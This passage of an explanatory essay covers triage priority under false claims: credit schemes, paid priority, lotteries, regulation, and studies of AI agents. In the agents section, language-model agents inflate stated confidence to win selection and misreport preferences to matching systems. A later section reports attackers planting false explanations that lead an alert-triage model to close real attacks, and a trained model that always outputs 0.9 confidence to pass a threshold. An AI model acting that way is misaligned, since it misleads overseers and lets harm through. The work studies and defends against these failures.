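|---|---|---|---|
| A and B (each) | 2, 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5, 1 | 1.5, 1.5, 0 |
| C | 0, 0, 6 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 3 |

Without credits, C lends her share for two rounds, gets nothing back, and ends with one unit while A and B have four each. With credits, all three end with three units. This seems fair if A and B could have postponed some of their work. But if their need was constant and urgent, the system left them with nothing in round 3 because they had needed more than their share in rounds 1 and 2. LendRecoup guarantees that users get at least as much in total as their own shares would have given them, but not that they get help in the round when they need it.

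Giving bigger shares to people with greater need would solve this, but someone has to measure the need. Zahedi and Freeman's simulations, which used demand records from a Google computing cluster, set each user's share equal to that user's average demand. Under Karma, an earlier credit system, about 36% of users did worse than if they had kept their shares to themselves, though the worst-off lost only about 4%. Under LendRecoup nobody did worse, but the same was true of a simple rule with no credits. The simulations don't show what happens to people whose shares are too small for their needs.

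Credits also create a new way to cheat. In another example, a user who needs one unit in the first round pretends to need nothing, earns credit for it, and ends up with 4.5 useful units over five rounds instead of 4. Zahedi and Freeman prove that no system that treats users alike can honour credits in their sense, waste nothing and make honesty each user's best strategy over time. LendRecoup ensures only that users can't gain from a lie in the round in which they tell it.

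### Paying for priority

An operator can also sell priority. Haviv and Ravner (2016), in *Strategic Bidding in an Accumulating Priority Queue*, analyse a queue in which each customer's priority grows with waiting time, at a rate proportional to what they pay. Customers bid without seeing the queue, and each weighs the payment against the expected harm from waiting. Those harmed more by delay bid more, so the bids sort customers without an audit.

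If everyone finds waiting equally costly, the bidding achieves nothing. Each customer bids

cost per minute of waiting × r × W0 / (1 − r),

where r is the load and W0 is the average time until the current consultation ends. In the clinic this comes to the value of 0.9 × 9 / 0.1 = 81 minutes. Since all the bids are the same, patients go in order of arrival and wait 90 minutes, as they would have done for nothing. They would all be better off bidding zero, but then anyone who paid a penny would go straight to the front. At least the operator receives the money, whereas nobody benefits from the effort that patients put into exaggerating.

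The bids also don't reflect how long each job takes, although the most efficient order depends on each job's cost of waiting divided by its service time. Haviv and Ravner therefore propose a price that also depends on service time. On a language-model server, that price would depend on length forecasts, which customers could game.

Customers may lose even when the sorting works. *Priority Queues and Consumer Surplus* (Lariviere, 2018) compares a single line with a fast and a slow class at different prices, keeping the number of customers the same. Two classes always bring in more revenue and raise total welfare, which includes that revenue. But if all customers value the service equally and differ only in how much they mind waiting, customers as a group almost always end up worse off. Every customer can even lose, because the slow class can cost more than the single line did. Lariviere also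 notes that when the British telecoms company EE let callers jump its helpline queue for 50p in 2014, customers threatened to leave.

For a clinic, the bigger problem is that willingness to pay is different from urgency. A lawyer with a cold might pay £80 to save 99 minutes, while a cleaner with chest pain can afford only £15. Ben-Porath and colleagues point out that if a claimant's desire for something is unrelated to the good it would do, giving it to the person who values it most is no better than choosing at random. In a clinic, it could be worse than random if poorer patients are also sicker. Lariviere leaves emergency departments out of the analysis because their staff sort patients by need instead of letting them choose a class. Prices fit a commercial language-model service better, since the provider usually has no view about whose work matters most.

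### Lotteries for the close cases

Applicants competing for a limited number of places can waste a lot of effort on small differences. Suppose 100 applicants have honest scores, one at each score from 1 to 100, and there are 50 places. Exaggerating by one point takes effort worth a tenth of a place to the applicant. To keep out everyone with an honest score of 50 or less, the organiser has to set the bar at 60, where the applicant at 50 would only break even by exaggerating. The nine applicants at 51 to 59 then exaggerate by a total of 45 points to reach the bar, which takes effort worth four and a half places.

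The organiser could instead give a place to everyone scoring 56 or above and hold a weighted lottery for the other five places among the ten applicants scoring 46 to 55. Each extra point would raise an applicant's chance by ten percentage points, from 5% at 46 to 95% at 55. As under the clinic's random rule, applicants would then gain no more from an extra point than they lose by exaggerating to get it, so nobody exaggerates. On average, only 1.25 of the 50 places go to applicants who should have missed out, and these applicants score about three points less than the people they displace.

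Li and Qiu (2026), in *Allocating Resources under Strategic Misrepresentation*, prove that some randomness of this kind is worthwhile whenever there are enough applicants. Their designer wants places to go to the most deserving people but also wants to limit the effort applicants put into misrepresentation. When the number of places grows along with the number of applicants, as in public housing, the best rule holds a lottery among applicants around the cut-off. Those in the lottery no longer gain by exaggerating, and applicants slightly above them no longer have to exaggerate to stay ahead. In any given range of scores, the designer should either remove the incentive to exaggerate completely or rank people strictly and accept the effort they put into exaggerating, rather than allow a little exaggeration.

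When there is only one prize, such as a large contract, the best rule gets closer to a contest in which the highest score wins as the number of applicants grows. But a small lottery among the very best applicants remains valuable, because they are almost equally deserving and would otherwise spend heavily to beat one another. Li and Qiu also cite a study of university admissions in Turkey, in which assigning seats at random to lower-scoring students reduced stress for everyone.

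Lotteries can also make up for weak penalties. *Optimal Allocation With Ex Post Verification And Limited Penalties* (2017) deals with awarding a prize when the winner faces only a limited penalty for a false claim. When there are many claimants, the best rule shortlists everyone who reports a value above a threshold, adds a fraction of those who report less, and draws the winner at random from the shortlist. Including some people who honestly report a low value presumably helps because it gives them something to lose by lying.

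In triage, a lottery has the same drawbacks as the random labels discussed earlier, so it is better suited to decisions where a slightly wrong choice does little harm.

### AI agents as claimants

Priority claims increasingly come from programs acting for someone else. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies teams of language-model agents that each contribute a document or an answer and state their confidence in it. A coordinator passes on the contributions with the highest stated confidence, so stated confidence works as a priority label that agents give their own work.

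In the main experiment, six agents built on Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro models competed for two places on each of 200 web-search questions. When the instructions rewarded selection, the agents' stated confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, was on average 0.22 higher than when they were neutrally asked to report it again. Of the agents that could gain a place by inflating their stated confidence, 95.8% raised it past the cut-off.

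The usual remedy is to reward accuracy with a Brier score, which deducts the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the contribution proves relevant, 0 if not). An agent that overstates its honest estimate by d lowers its score by d² on average. If its estimate is 0.60 and the cut-off is 0.70, reporting 0.70 lowers its average score by only about 0.01, so it still gains by exaggerating if selection is worth more than that. Brier scoring reduced the share of agents crossing the cut-off to 51.6%.

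Zhou and colleagues propose a payment rule that they call audited pivot scoring:

1. The platform deducts whatever selection is worth to the agent.
2. It checks a random sample of contributions, including ones that the coordinator rejected, and pays selected agents whose contributions prove relevant.
3. It charges each agent for the expected value that others lose because of its selection.
4. It adds a Brier score for the contributions it checked.

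The platform divides any payment that depends on a check by the probability of a check, so an agent expects the same amount however rarely the platform checks. Suppose there is one place, agent A's honest estimate is 0.6, and agent B reports 0.7. If A reports 0.8, it displaces B. A then expects to earn 0.6 for relevance, but it pays 0.7 for displacing B and loses another 0.04 for inaccuracy. If A's honest estimate had been 0.8, the same report would have gained it 0.1. Under the model's assumptions, an agent's honest estimate is always its single best report.

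The researchers tested this rule only with agents that had a tool showing the expected payoff of each possible report, though the agents still chose what to report. For comparison, the researchers used a simpler rule that keeps steps 1 and 4 but drops the payment for relevance and the charge for displacing others.

| Payment rule | Payoff tool | Agents crossing the cut-off | Selections identical to those from honest reports |
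|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for selection | No | 95.8% | – |
| Reward for selection and Brier score | No | 51.6% | – |
| Reward for selection and Brier score | Yes | 75.3% | 0% |
| Simpler rule | Yes | 2.1% | 92.5% |
| Audited pivot scoring | Yes | 0.8% | 85.5% |

The 0.8% is best compared with the 75.3% in the third row, where the agents had the same tool. The tool seems to have made inflation more common under the ordinary Brier score, presumably because it showed the agents that inflating was to their advantage. Most of the improvement came from cancelling the reward for selection, which the simpler rule also does. The full rule does better when agents misjudge their payoffs. In a simulation with small errors of this kind, the share of reports that wrongly changed the selection fell from 18.6% to 11.2% under the full rule.

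Both rules require the platform to know what selection is worth to an agent. When the platform's figure was off by 5%, audited pivot scoring reproduced the honest selection only 46.5% of the time, and the simpler rule did so about 15% of the time. Rare checks also made payments erratic: when the platform checked one contribution in ten, the variance of payments was 15 to 30 times as high as with full checking. The theory doesn't cover agents that collude or change the contribution itself to look more relevant.

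Language-model agents can also work out when lying helps them. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026) had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash submit ranked lists of jobs, schools or nurseries. Under one assignment rule, the Boston mechanism, every acceptance is final at once. A student who lists a popular school first and misses out may find her second choice already full, so she may do better by listing a safer school first. Under another rule, deferred acceptance, schools hold offers provisionally until the end, and a false list can't help the student.

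The agents' honesty depended heavily on the matching rule. Under deferred acceptance, they nearly always reported honestly. In the two sets of preferences comparable with an earlier experiment on people, the agents were honest 95% of the time and the people about 55%. Under the Boston mechanism, the agents often misreported, and doing so frequently got them a better match, sometimes leaving another agent with a worse one.

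Honesty depended on more than the rule. Lying can't help under a third rule, top trading cycles, either, yet Gemini misreported in roughly 10% to 30% of cases. GPT-5.2 was less honest when the same problem was about jobs instead of schools. Some agents named the mechanism in their reasoning although the instructions hadn't, so they may have been recalling textbook advice. They might do worse in an unfamiliar queue, though newer models may be better at spotting an opportunity to lie.

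Hoshino and colleagues suggest that markets with AI agents may need stricter guarantees against profitable lying than markets with people. A clinic whose patients let an assistant write their messages might need stricter guarantees too. In the earlier example, patients disliked exaggerating as much as waiting 150 minutes, partly because they had to learn what to write. If an assistant reduced that dislike by just over a third, it would be equivalent to less than the 99 minutes that a lone exaggerator saves, and patients who had been honest would start to exaggerate.

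## Limiting and checking what the label decides

Some false claims will get past any check or penalty, and penalties don't help an urgent patient whom the model mistakenly labels low priority. A clinic can prepare for both problems by limiting which decisions depend on the label alone and by measuring afterwards how often labels were wrong.

### Rules the model can't overrule

The simplest restriction is a fixed list of danger signs. If a patient ticks "chest pain" or "trouble breathing", the software sends the message straight to a nurse, whatever score the model gives it. NHS 111, the largest national triage service in England, works mainly by fixed rules. Shaw and colleagues note that when information is limited, such systems may send patients to a higher level of care as a precaution. Staff can read a list and see what it does, and text that misleads a model has no effect on a tick box.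 But a list covers only the dangers its writers anticipated, and a patient who mistakes a heart attack for indigestion may not tick any of them.

A clinic can combine a list with a model. Suppose the list catches 60% of urgent patients and the model catches 75%. Each also flags 10% of routine patients, and their mistakes are unrelated. At a load of 0.9, the waits depend on how the clinic combines the two:

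| Who gets a high label | Urgent patients caught | Routine patients flagged | Average urgent wait | Wait of a missed urgent patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone the model flags | 75% | 10% | 37 min | 113 min |
| Anyone the list or the model flags | 90% | 19% | 24 min | 128 min |
| Only patients whom both flag | 45% | 1% | 59 min | 99 min |

In the second row, the model can add patients to the fast line but can't remove anyone the list put there. In the last row, it can only remove patients from that line, and urgent patients wait more than twice as long. The real differences would probably be smaller, because the list and the model tend to fail on the same vague messages.

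If a label can only raise priority, false claims stay in the fast line. Suppose every urgent patient and half of the routine ones report a listed symptom and get a flag, which puts them in the fast line. Urgent patients then wait 20 minutes on average. Now suppose the model can cancel flags, and it cancels half of the false ones and one in ten of the true ones. The fast line gets shorter, but the average urgent wait rises to 26 minutes because urgent patients who lose their flags wait more than two hours. Even with this much exaggeration, cancelling flags shortens the average urgent wait only if the model cancels fewer than about one true flag in 22.

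Cancelling flags might still deter people from exaggerating, but the clinic can get the same deterrent more safely by letting only nurses cancel them.

The clinic can also send a message to a nurse whenever the model is unsure. This helps only if the model tends to be less confident when it is wrong, but the chatbots in the psychiatric test were highly confident about every emergency they missed.

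### A language model that closes security alerts

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) tested several of these restrictions on security alerts. It simulated a company of 200 people, modelled on Google's public descriptions of its systems, with 26 types of attack and plenty of harmless activity that resembled them. Conventional software combined suspicious events into alerts and gave each a risk score. A language model then read each alert and could close it so that no analyst would see it. Closing an alert is more serious than giving a patient a low label, because the patient stays in the queue.

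In the first experiment, the conventional software had detected 39 attacks. The restricted version in the table could close an alert only if the alert's risk score was below 0.9 and the model output a confidence of at least 0.9.

| Who checks the alerts before the analysts | False alarms per day | Detected attacks left with no alert |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 32.7 | 0 of 39 |
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | 2.7 | 17 (44%) |
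| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, restricted | 7.3 | 11 (28%) |
| Gemini 4 | 3.3 | 12 (31%) |

The models removed about 90% of the false alarms, but they also judged many real attacks to be harmless. Counting only the false alarms removed would hide this failure. The models didn't invent evidence, since no answer cited an event missing from the alert.

Attackers could make this worse by writing in fields they controlled. Direct orders to the model almost never worked, though they had worked well on document rankers. False but plausible explanations for the activity worked better. Canale had another model write these explanations and try again after seeing each verdict. Of the attacks that flash-lite had not closed by itself, it closed 22% after one attempt and 56% within eight, or 30% within eight with the restrictions. Gemini 4 closed 17%, or 8% with the restrictions. Telling a model to treat these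 fields as data doesn't solve the problem, because a false explanation is data, just as a false report of chest pain is.

Canale then built a pipeline in which a fixed policy acts before the model. The policy sends alerts with a risk score of 0.9 or more, along with rare, severe signals, straight to analysts. The model can close the rest only if it states a confidence of at least 0.9. In three simulated worlds, each covering two days, the software detected 127 of 209 attacks. Of these, 102 reached analysts regardless of the model's answer, and the other 25 depended on that answer. Gemini 4 reduced false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day, and all 25 of those attacks still reached analysts.

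The model was still not reliable. It closed 109 alerts that contained evidence of an attack, but each of those attacks had another alert that stayed open, because the software raises alerts on every account and device an attack touches. A patient usually sends one message, so a clinic that copied this design would usually have no second alert if the model wrongly closed the first. Better alerts also explain much of the improvement. In one of the worlds, the same model kept 37% of all attacks with the older kind of alert and 67% with the newer kind, with equally few false alarms.

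In three new worlds, Gemini 4 lost four attacks, including two of types that Canale had left out when tuning the detection rules. The whole pipeline was weak against such types. In the original worlds, it detected 88% of attacks of the types used for tuning but only 17% of the others. A clinic's list of danger signs could have the same gap.

The confidence requirement failed for a small model that Canale trained for the job. Every training example had a confidence of 0.9, so the model output 0.9 for every answer and always met the requirement. One version missed 15 of the 25 attacks. Canale suggests, but did not test, calculating confidence from the probability the model assigns to its verdict and checking it against alerts the model hasn't seen.

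How developers reward a model in training can also affect when it asks for help. In a further stage of training, the small model earned 1 point for closing a false alarm and lost 1 for closing an attack. Sending an alert to an analyst earned 0.5 if it was an attack and nothing if it wasn't. If p is the chance that an alert is an attack, closing it earns 1 − 2p on average and sending it on earns 0.5p, so the reward favours closing any alert with less than a 40% chance of being an attack. After this training, the model closed between 43% and 86% of alerts about unfamiliar attack types, compared with 36% before. Canale considers the reward a likely but unproven explanation. A clinic that trained a triage model would also have to choose these numbers, and should set a far larger penalty for missing an emergency.

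### The time reviewers have

Analysts can't avoid these losses by reading everything, because there is too much to read. In Canale's simulation, simple rules that match known attack patterns found 73% of attacks but raised 4,640 false alarms a day. Canale therefore judged each method by how many attacks it found before producing ten false alarms a day. When the simulated company had ten times as many people and ten times the traffic, one of the better methods found 32% of attacks within that limit, down from 62%. Detection may be harder in practice, because the simulation contains dozens of attacks a day, far more than a company of 200 people would face. Real analysts would therefore spend more of their time on false alarms. On real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, Canale's pipelines found the known intrusions within the limit only once.

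Human review is also slower. When a person reviewed every alert, the simulated team contained 32 attacks, took a median of 28.7 minutes, and needed 76 reviews a day. Automatic containment took 8.9 minutes and needed 6 reviews, but it contained 17 attacks, and 2 of its 16 daily actions targeted harmless activity.

Sending unclear messages to a person for review is a safeguard only if that person has time to spare. Suppose the model in a busy clinic is unsure about 30% of messages and each takes three minutes to review, which adds about five minutes of work an hour. If the clinician does it between consultations, the load rises from 0.9 to 0.98 and the average wait rises from 90 minutes to more than eight hours.

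### Finding the patients the model missed

A clinic can compare labels with later outcomes, for example by counting how many low-labelled patients went to an emergency department within a week. This catches some mistakes but misses mislabelled patients who recovered or went elsewhere. To estimate how many urgent cases the model labels low, the clinic also has to review a random sample of low-labelled messages. Reviewing only messages with low-confidence labels would miss mistakes the model made with high confidence.

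Suppose 1% of low-labelled cases are really urgent. The chance that n reviews find none of them is 0.99 multiplied by itself n times, so the clinic needs

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n = 299.

At a rate of 1%, about 300 reviews give a 95% chance of finding at least one urgent case. If none turns up, the clinic can be fairly confident that the rate is below 1%, though not that it is zero. A nurse who recognises only half of the urgent cases from the text would need about 600 reviews for the same confidence.

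Reviewing 300 messages is a lot of work for a small clinic. A clinic that opens for eight hours a day labels about 35 messages low each day, so 300 reviews would cover nearly nine days of low-labelled messages. If the clinic reviewed one in ten, reaching 300 would take about four months. Serious failures take fewer reviews to detect. If the model misses a quarter of all urgent patients, as in the earlier example, almost 6% of low-labelled cases are urgent, and 50 reviews are enough for a 95% chance of finding one. Detecting a change takes many more. For an 80% chance of detecting that the rate has doubled from 1% to 2%, the clinic would need to review about 2,300 messages before the change and 2,300 after.

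An average can also hide the fact that the model works badly for one group of patients. If it misses 20% of urgent patients who write fluent English and 45% of those who need a translator, and a fifth of urgent patients need a translator, the overall figure is 25%. A random sample may contain too few translated messages to reveal this. If they make up 5% of low-labelled messages, a sample of 300 includes about 15. If 1% of translated messages with low labels are urgent, the clinic has only a 14% chance of finding an urgent one among those 15. The clinic would have to sample translated messages separately, or pool its results with other clinics.

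### When high labels become more common

The share of patients with a high label takes much less work to track. In a month of 20 working days, the example clinic receives about 860 messages and should label about 170 high. Chance would seldom push the number of high labels above 200. A rise to 200 could mean that only 4% of routine patients had started to exaggerate. At the tipping point calculated earlier, where 39% of them exaggerate and the habit sustains itself, just over half of all patients would have a high label. By watching this share, a clinic could react long before exaggeration became normal.

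A rise in high-priority labels can have innocent causes, such as a flu outbreak or an update to the model, so the clinic should also check a sample of the patients who received them. If the same share are urgent as before, patients are probably sicker. If a smaller share are, either patients are exaggerating or the model has become worse, and someone has to read the messages to find out which.

Standard accuracy measures may not give the same warning. Canale trained a classifier on three months of real software files and set its threshold so that 0.1% of harmless files would trigger an alarm. Over the next eleven months, the classifier still ranked malicious files above harmless ones almost perfectly, but its false alarm rate reached 0.35% in one month and 0.62% in another. Canale therefore advises operators to monitor how often alarms go off, not just how well the classifier ranks files.

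### Reviewers who follow the label

All of these safeguards rely on people noticing when the model is wrong. A nurse who sees "low priority" above a message may read it less carefully, or may doubt her own judgement. If she always follows the label, her review adds work without correcting any errors.

Shaw and colleagues report that people still make the final decisions in NHS triage that uses AI, but list staff trust in the tools among the things that affect how well triage works. In a related setting, the doctors in Obermeyer and colleagues' study corrected only a small part of the software's error, though the study doesn't show why. The doctors may have trusted the score, or lacked the time or information to question it.

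A clinic could directly measure how much nurses defer to the label by hiding it on a random selection of messages. Suppose nurses judge 6 in 100 messages labelled low priority to be urgent when they can't see the label, and 2 in 100 when they can. Seeing the label then leads them to judge four fewer messages in every hundred urgent, and the clinic can check whether those four patients were urgent. If they were, nurses should record their own judgement before seeing the model's. This takes longer than approving a label, so it may be practical only for a sample of messages.

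### The Patchs trial

*AI triage in general practice* (ISRCTN, 2024), a public registry entry, describes a planned University of Manchester trial of AI triage in Patchs, an online consultation system used by general practices. The trial would randomly assign at least 20 practices to use the AI feature for a year and at least 20 others to use Patchs without it. In practices with the feature, staff see a flag on messages that the model classifies as urgent or an emergency, and patients get advice on what to do, such as going to an emergency department.

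The researchers expected at least 2,928 urgent or emergency requests across the 40 practices. The main outcome is the share of these requests that practices take too long to complete. They also planned to measure the model's accuracy and its effects on different groups of patients. The trial was due to finish in April 2026, and the registry lists no results.

Each practice can expect about six requests a month. If the model missed a quarter of them, a practice would have only one or two missed patients a month to learn from, and might not recognise them. Most practices will therefore need evidence pooled from many others.

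Practice staff decide which requests count as urgent, so deference to the AI's flags could complicate the results. If staff with the AI feature see the flags before deciding, they may not count an urgent message that has no flag, and the feature would look better than it is. Practices in the comparison group could also ask for the feature during the trial, which would make any benefit harder to detect. The researchers reduced another source of bias by not learning which practices had the feature until after the analysis.

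The registry entry lists no measure of exaggeration. The researchers could still look for signs of it in the year of messages by comparing the wording and the share of flagged requests in the first months with those in the last.

### Triage under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act classes some triage systems as high-risk, which subjects them to requirements intended to make them accurate, safe and non-discriminatory. The category covers AI that evaluates emergency calls, dispatches emergency services, decides which calls they answer first or triages emergency patients.

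The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) classify software that sorts calls to 112, the European emergency number, by urgency as high-risk, along with software that prioritises patients in an emergency department without assessing them clinically, but not software that only transcribes calls. In another example, a system alerts a call-taker that a waiting call seems life-threatening, and the call-taker decides what to do. This alert closely resembles a label that can only raise priority. The Commission still counts the system as high-risk, so leaving the final decision to a person doesn't exempt a system.

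These examples all concern emergencies, and it is less clear how the Act treats a general practice that sorts ordinary messages. A separate category covers AI that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential services, including health care. The European Commission's web page *Essential Services* lists a system that ranks people for limited hours of home care as an example of that category. A public clinic's queue could arguably belong in the category too.

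The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk requirements. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses described above, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices. A triage system that is a medical device follows the later date if it meets the Act's conditions for such products. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that these dates are fixed, even if technical standards aren't ready.

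Systems already in use on the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change, so a public hospital could use an existing triage model for several more years before the requirements apply to it.

The same regulation makes it easier to check whether a model works equally well for different groups. Developers of high-risk systems could already process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, when this was strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The regulation extends that permission to the organisations that use the systems. In triage, these are the organisations that can find out what happened to the patients.
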